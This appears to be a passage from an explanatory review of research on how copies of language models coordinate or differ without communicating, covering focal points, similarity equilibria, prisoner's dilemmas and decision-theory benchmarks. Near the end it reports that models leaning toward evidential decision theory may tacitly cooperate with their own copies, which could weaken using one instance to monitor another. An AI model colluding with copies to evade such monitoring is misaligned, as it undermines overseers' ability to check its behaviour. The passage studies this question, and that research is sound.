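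The models' written reasoning may explain part of the problem. When they had to differ, they mostly wrote about choosing something obscure. This is reasonable for a person playing with a stranger, but two copies that search for an obscure city in the same way may pick the same one. The resulting policy doesn't even pass the causal test, because if the twin tends to name certain obscure cities, an instance would do better by changing only its own answer to a city the twin never names.

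Ballestero and colleagues also told each model that the other player was an identical copy. The agreement rate rose by 1.7 percentage points when the instances had to match and fell by 2.0 points when they had to differ. In the second case the models wrote more about randomizing, but their choices hardly changed. Telling each instance to answer as a particular person, with a given age, occupation and other traits, made the models behave more like people, but they were still worse than people at choosing differently from each other.

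A higher temperature lowered the agreement rate in all three versions of the questions, and a lower one raised it. No single temperature is therefore best for a developer whose instances must match on some tasks and differ on others. The randomness can also come from the input, as Ballestero and colleagues' theory allows. The developer could add a random number to each prompt and tell the instance to use it to pick from a numbered list. The instance would then only have to follow a rule, and its choices would be as evenly distributed as the developer's random numbers.

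Models varied widely around the averages. Instances of Google's Gemma 3 27B gave matching answers 93% of the time even when they were rewarded for differing, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-R1. So sharing weights and a prompt does not by itself determine how well instances manage to give different answers.

### Matching on what stands out

People who have to make the same choice without communicating often pick whatever stands out, such as the number 1 or a famous landmark. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people who had answered 28 multiple-choice questions in an earlier study, half of them in Amsterdam and half in Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders, and was told that its partner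 was "another LLM".

The score is the probability that two answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so blind guessing would score 1. The table gives the average scores when players earned a reward for matching. The two groups of models are Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, with about 70 billion weights each.

| Questions | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
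| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Each model column combines several versions from one family. When Aharon and colleagues mixed families, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham questions. Models from one family matched more often because their answers varied less.

The models and people often found different options salient. One question offered five prizes: champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People who had to match overwhelmingly chose money, and two of them agreed about 87% of the time. The models mostly chose chocolate and agreed only 54% of the time, slightly less than the 56% when they didn't have to match. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. 1979 works as well as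 2000 for two copies, provided both choose it.

Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list. Some models wrote that another language model would probably do the same. Aharon and colleagues call this heuristic largely uninformative, and it does fail when the two players see the options in different orders, as many pairs in this experiment did. But if two instances have exactly the same prompt, both see the same first option, so "always take the first" is one of the best shared policies. Shuffling the options puts the instances in different information sets and removes a convention that real copies might be able to use.

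### Thirteen models that knew they faced copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether instances can use the knowledge that they are copies. They told each instance that the other players were running the same model. The instances could not communicate and had no earlier rounds to learn from. Thirteen models played about 53,000 games in all. Two were proprietary frontier models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other eleven were open models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

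Most of the results come from seven kinds of two-player game, with two to ten actions per player. In one kind, both players gain by choosing the same action, and in another, called anti-coordination, both gain by choosing different ones. The rest mix common and conflicting interests. Each instance saw the payoffs and was told to maximise its own reward. It could state a probability for each action instead of drawing one at random, and Sinishaw and colleagues calculated the expected payoff from the two sets of probabilities. They rotated the names of the actions so that a model with a habit of choosing the first option wouldn't seem to be coordinating.

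Let a be the players' joint payoff, O the highest joint payoff in the game and W the lowest. Let N be the joint payoff in the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. The score is

(a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) if it is lower.

It is therefore 1 for the best outcome, 0 for the equilibrium and −1 for the worst outcome.

A score of 0 can be the worst or the best that copies with identical contexts can get, depending on the game. Suppose two players each choose between two actions and earn 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. The equilibrium that counts as 0 is for each player to flip a fair coin, which is also the worst shared policy, as it was for the taxis with large groups. The copies therefore can't score below 0, and they score 1 if they always take the same action. If the players instead earn 1 for differing, the fair coin still counts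 as 0 but is the best shared policy, so the copies can't score above 0.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a perfect 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four kinds and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. The smaller models did best in games where matching actions helps. Several of them, including the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination. With two actions, a score of −0.5 means the copies choose the same action three times out of four. These models could have scored 0 by stating equal probabilities, so poor random draws can't explain their low scores. Larger models did not consistently outperform smaller ones, and the number of actions made little difference.

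### Whether the players had numbers

GPT-5.6 Luna must have scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination, because that game was not among the three in which it scored lower. Two copies with the same context cannot score that high in the standard version of the game, however well they reason. This suggests that something in the prompts distinguished the instances.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the instances saw their player numbers. Sinishaw and colleagues write that they queried the two instances as "Players 1 and 2", but they later attribute the failures in anti-coordination to the lack of any player number that could break the tie. If the instances did see their numbers, they could earn the highest score with a simple rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 the second". The two frontier models' success would then show that their instances can settle on such a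 rule without discussing it, which Yuan and colleagues' instances failed to do with the labels "Leader" and "Follower". It would not show that unlabelled copies can take different roles, and the smaller models would have failed because they did not use a label they had.

In the battle of the sexes game, the players can be distinguished by their payoffs, because both do better if they match but each prefers to match on a different action. In Sinishaw and colleagues' example, if both choose A, one gets 3 and the other 2, while in the equilibrium where both randomize, each gets only 1.2 on average. Some smaller models scored far below 0 in this game, with Gemma 4 e4B at −0.88, as would happen if each copy chose the action it prefers.

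Many of these games also lack a common payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual defection, the only equilibrium, counts as 0, and most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. If one developer collected both players' rewards, that developer would earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. But the instances were told to maximise their own rewards, and cooperation fails the causal test for a player with that goal. The scores are therefore evidence about whether a model treats its twin's choice as linked to its own, not about how well a common-payoff team finds its best policy.

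### Larger teams

In the remaining games, Sinishaw and colleagues formed two teams of two or three instances each. The outcome depended on how many members of each team chose each action. They left the two frontier models out of these games because of cost, so the results don't cover the models that had done best in pairs.

With two actions, every model scored above 0 in a game where both teams earn a reward if each reaches a target number. The best score was 0.59, by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In three of the other games, most models scored below 0, some as low as −0.49. With three actions, nearly all the scores were negative, and only DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 4 e4B stayed clearly above 0 in the target game, at 0.21 and 0.24.

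Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the instances had too many possibilities to consider. Three team members can split between two actions in four ways, but among three actions in ten ways. This could explain the failures in games where the team has to split up in a particular way. It is less convincing for the coordination game, where both teams earn more when their shares of each action are close. If all the instances picked the same action, the shares would be identical, and no instance would have to consider how its teammates might split. Yet Gemma 4 e4B fell from 0.13 to −0.12 in that game when the third action was added.

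## When the copies are only partly alike

Two instances with different prompts, or two models with similar training, are not exact copies, but they may still tend to choose alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) describes such cases with a probability b. When a player considers changing its policy, it assigns probability b to another player making the same change.

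### A change that others may join

The definition applies to games with interchangeable players, whether or not they have a common payoff. All players start with the same policy. One of them considers switching to a different policy and assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the original policy. If no switch would raise that player's expected payoff, the original policy is a similarity equilibrium.

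With two players, the expected payoff from switching is

(1 − b) × (payoff if only this player switches) + b × (payoff if both switch).

At b = 0 the player considers only unilateral deviations, so a similarity equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy. At b = 1 everyone switches together, so only the best shared policy is an equilibrium. The absentminded driver uses b = 0 when he takes his choice at the other intersection as given, and b = 1 when he plans in the bar.

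Here b measures how far a change to one player's strategy would also change the other's, not how often the two take the same action. Two taxis that toss separate fair coins make the same trip only half the time, but b is 1 if any change to one taxi's odds would also be a change to the other's. Two unrelated programs that always exit take the same action every time, but b is 0 because rewriting one doesn't change the other.

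### The A/B game between the two extremes

In the A/B game, matching on A earns 1, matching on B earns 2, and failing to match earns nothing. Suppose both copies always choose A. If one switches to B, its twin joins it with probability b, so it earns 2b on average. Staying with A earns 1, so all-A stops being an equilibrium once b exceeds 1/2. Switching only part of the time doesn't change this threshold. A copy that moves to B with probability y earns 1 − (1 + b)y + 3by² on average, and because this curve bends upwards, it is highest at y = 0 or y = 1.

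If both copies earned 100 for choosing B, all-A would fail whenever b exceeded 1/100, although it would still pass the causal test.

The policy that chooses B with probability 1/3 is at the bottom of the payoff curve. Only joint changes affect the payoff there, and all of them raise it, so the policy fails at any b above zero.

Kundu and colleagues prove that the best shared policy of two copies with a common payoff passes at every b. Neither copy can gain by switching alone, and the two can't gain by making the same switch together, so no weighted average of the two cases shows a gain.

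With three copies, a copy can gain by switching away from the best shared policy at intermediate values of b, even if it can't gain at either extreme. Suppose the copies earn 1 if all choose A, 2.1 if exactly two choose B, and nothing otherwise. The best shared policy is for all to choose A, since policies that often choose B earn at most about 0.98. A copy that switches to B alone earns nothing, and so do three copies that switch together. But at b = 1/2, a copy that switches has a 1/2 chance of being joined by exactly one other, so it earns 1.05 on average, which is more than the 1 it would earn by staying with A.

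### How much near-copies can lose

Let R be the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. In a similarity equilibrium with n players, each player's payoff is below that of the best shared policy by at most

R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹).

To see why, suppose one player considers switching to the best shared policy. With probability bⁿ⁻¹, all the others switch too, and the player gets that policy's full payoff. Otherwise, it gets at most R less. If the switch doesn't look worthwhile, the current policy can't be much worse than the best one.

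The A/B game reaches this limit. R is 2, so at b = 1/2 a copy can lose at most 1. All-A is still an equilibrium there, and it earns exactly 1 less than all-B.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the team grows. At b = 0.95, the possible loss is 0.05 of the payoff range for two players, about 0.37 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Limiting the loss to 0.05 for ten players requires a b of about 0.994. The A/B game changes in the same way if ten copies earn 2 only when all choose B and 1 only when all choose A. A copy that switches from all-A then earns 2b⁹ on average, so no copy gains by switching until b exceeds about 0.93.

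In some games the loss disappears before b reaches 1. If any small joint departure from the best shared policy lowers the payoff in proportion to its size, that policy is the only similarity equilibrium once b is close enough to 1. Policies that randomize don't meet this condition, because the payoff curve is flat at its peak.

For values of b between 0 and 1, there may be no equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues give an example with two sellers who each name a whole-number price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. At b = 0.45, if both charge 2, a seller who raises its price to 5 expects 0.45 × 5 = 2.25, which is more than the 2 it earns by staying. If both charge 5, a seller who drops to 4 expects 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 4 = 5.1, which is more than the 5 it earns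 by staying. No other policy is stable either, and the same is true for every b between 0.4 and 0.5.

### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models respond to similarity in this way. Most of their experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which the players do not share a common payoff. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. Starting from mutual defection, a player that switches to cooperation expects 2b instead of 1, so under the theory it should cooperate when b is above 1/2.

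The experiments are therefore about agents with separate goals. Members of a common-payoff team wouldn't need to be similar to cooperate in this game, because each one who cooperates adds 1 to the players' total whatever the other does.

Kundu and colleagues told each of nine models that both agents were trying to maximise their own points, and that the other agent's decision-making was between 0% and 100% similar to its own, in steps of ten. They collected ten answers for each setting. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

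Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

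Changing the payoffs gave better evidence that some models were calculating. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and then to 10, and the lone defector's reward to 6 and then to 11, the theoretical threshold fell to 20% and then to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the threshold, and it made little difference to the models' choices. With more reasoning, Gemini switched sharply to cooperation at 50% in the standard game. Several models wrote out the calculation, treating the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice and assuming that it would otherwise defect.

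Other results fit the theory less well. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated after reading only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the agents differed, Gemma cooperated only at 0%, and Claude never cooperated.

In a game where three players could each pay into a shared pot, DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time. A contributor gains whenever another player joins, even if the third doesn't, so the theoretical threshold for contributing is still 50% similarity, and by that standard these models contributed too little. Kundu and colleagues suggest that a model might be discouraged because, at 50% similarity, both of the others would join it only a quarter of the time.

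### Scores that measure nothing

In further tests, the prompt also named the source of the similarity score. Some scores supposedly came from the models' answers to moral dilemmas, personality questions or difficult exams. Others came from coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to the two agents, so they carried no information about how either agent decides.

Gemini and Claude responded to the random scores much as they did to the other scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised them as noise, but when the random sequences matched completely, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Kundu and colleagues warn that a similarity score may be "merely a persuasive label" unless it is evidence about what the other player will do.

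Scores from real tests can be unreliable too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models' answers seldom agreed, so their similarity scores were low. Pairs given these scores defected almost every time and earned an average of 1.02 points each. Kundu and colleagues also had each model estimate the similarity after reading the other's answers and reasoning. These estimates were much higher, and average earnings rose to 1.62. The models were the same in both cases, so at least one of the two methods was a poor guide to b.

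### Correlation and control

GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning at 100% similarity was that defecting earns more whatever the other player does, that the other player reasons the same way, and that both will therefore defect. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation will also defect at any score, so their equilibrium requires at least some evidential reasoning.

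The objection is that a copy's choice can be correlated with its twin's without controlling it. Suppose a gene causes both heart attacks and late waking. Waking late is then evidence of a higher risk of heart attack, but setting an alarm doesn't lower that risk. Similarly, a copy that chooses B gets good news about its twin's choice but doesn't affect it. In the A/B game, a copy that considers only what its choice causes will choose A if it expects its twin to choose A, however alike they are.

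One reply goes back to Douglas Hofstadter, who proposed the idea of "superrationality" in 1983. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) explains that ideal reasoners who face the same problem must reach the same answer, as they would in arithmetic, because they share the same logic and assumptions. This is close to a literal description of two programs with the same code and input. They will have the same probability of cooperating, so their reasoning can't lead one to change its policy while the other doesn't. The gene, by contrast, doesn't do the sleeper's reasoning about whether to set an alarm.

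GPT-5.4 mini defected even though it accepted that both players would reach the same answer. To conclude that it should cooperate, a copy must also evaluate each possible answer as if both players gave it. Functional decision theory is built on this step, since it has an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. A causal decision theorist can agree that a programmer should choose the copies' code this way but deny that a running copy should reason this way.

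The reply is weaker for intermediate values of b. Two models that gave the same answer to 70% of past questions may have agreed only because they learned from similar text. If one of them finds an unusual argument for cooperating, the other may differ on exactly that point. An estimate of b based on past agreement is then more like the evidence about the gene.

A causal theorist can accept b as the probability that a copy installs a software update. Suppose a developer installs a new policy on one copy, and each of the other copies independently installs it with probability b. The developer causes every switch, so the formula gives the actual expected payoff of releasing the update. For two copies that always choose A, an update to B is worth releasing if the other copy is more likely than not to install it. For the ten copies that must all match, b has to be above 93%.

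### Shared reasoning and shared identity

A model might cooperate with its copy because it expects the copy to make the same choice, or because it favours anything it recognises as itself. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) separated these explanations in a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. Their cooperation therefore depended on the expected link between the choices.

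This finding suggests why, in *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), models contributed different amounts to a shared pot when told that the other players were instances of the same model. The models may have been inferring how those players would behave. Za and colleagues also found that different model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be "rational", so developers can't assume that this word will make agents cooperate or defect.

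Agents can also estimate their similarity themselves. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) model agents that predict their own behaviour and their environment together. When such an agent considers an action, its prediction of what others will do can change too, without anyone giving it a similarity score. Standard game theory instead treats an agent's decision as separate from the surroundings it predicts.

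Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its partner runs the same program. The same program would match its choices every time, while an unrelated one would match half the time by chance. After four matches in a row, Bayes' rule raises the 10% to 64%. If the agent also expects an unrelated partner to defect, it now has enough reason to cooperate in the standard prisoner's dilemma. But if every sensible program would have made those four choices, the matches are no evidence of a shared program.

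*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents in simple social dilemmas. Agents that planned optimally settled into stable cooperation, where standard theory predicts mutual defection. The paper explains this with an "embedded equilibrium", in which an agent treats its own deliberation as evidence about a similar partner. Kundu and colleagues point out that these agents see full records of past play, so they can learn more about a partner than how similar it is. To rule this out, Kundu and colleagues gave their own players only a similarity score.

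### Which decision theory language models favour

Researchers often study a model's views on decision theory with Newcomb's problem. Box A holds $1,000, and a player can take either box B alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in B if it expected the player to take only B, or left B empty if it expected the player to take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only B, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is in the boxes.

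In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of questions about problems of this kind. DTBench, a benchmark based on such questions, has 407 with objectively correct answers and 130 that ask what the model itself would favour, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that did better on the first kind were more likely to favour evidential theory on the second. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in Anthropic's recent models. Accuracy and the preference for evidential theory also both rose when the models had more computing time to think.

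Anthropic points out that models that lean toward evidential decision theory may be better at cooperating with one another without communicating. This could make it harder to use one instance to monitor another, but it could also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with these models.

"Evidential" may not be quite the right word for what these models favour. Functional decision theory also recommends taking only box B, and the system card notes that the test doesn't measure agreement with it. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* found that major models from early 2026 take only box B, but would smoke in a puzzle where a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Someone who makes both choices is distinguishing a mere correlation from a prediction of their own decision, as functional theory does.

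The scores also depend on how the questions are written. Emery Cooper, who worked on the 2024 questions, points out that some of them also test other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to follow causal theory. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no", which counts as the causal answer, but a model could give that answer without favouring causal theory.

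Training can push a model toward causal decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each player earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled sixteen replies at a time, graded each by its average points against the other fifteen, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

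If twelve of the sixteen replies cooperate, each cooperator averages 0.47 points and each defector 1.6. Training therefore makes defection more likely, even though the copies would earn more if they all cooperated. The grading holds the other replies fixed, as causal theory does.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal theory as the correct decision theory. On the 130 questions about its own views, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and only 2 moved the other way. The experiment used an artificial setting designed to produce the effect with few resources, so we can't infer from it how strong the effect would be in ordinary training.

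The result also depends on grading each copy by its own points. If the researchers had graded each reply by the pair's total, the twelve cooperators would have averaged 1.73 and the four defectors 0.8, so training would have favoured cooperation. Causal theory also recommends cooperating in that case, so such training would not favour either theory over the other.
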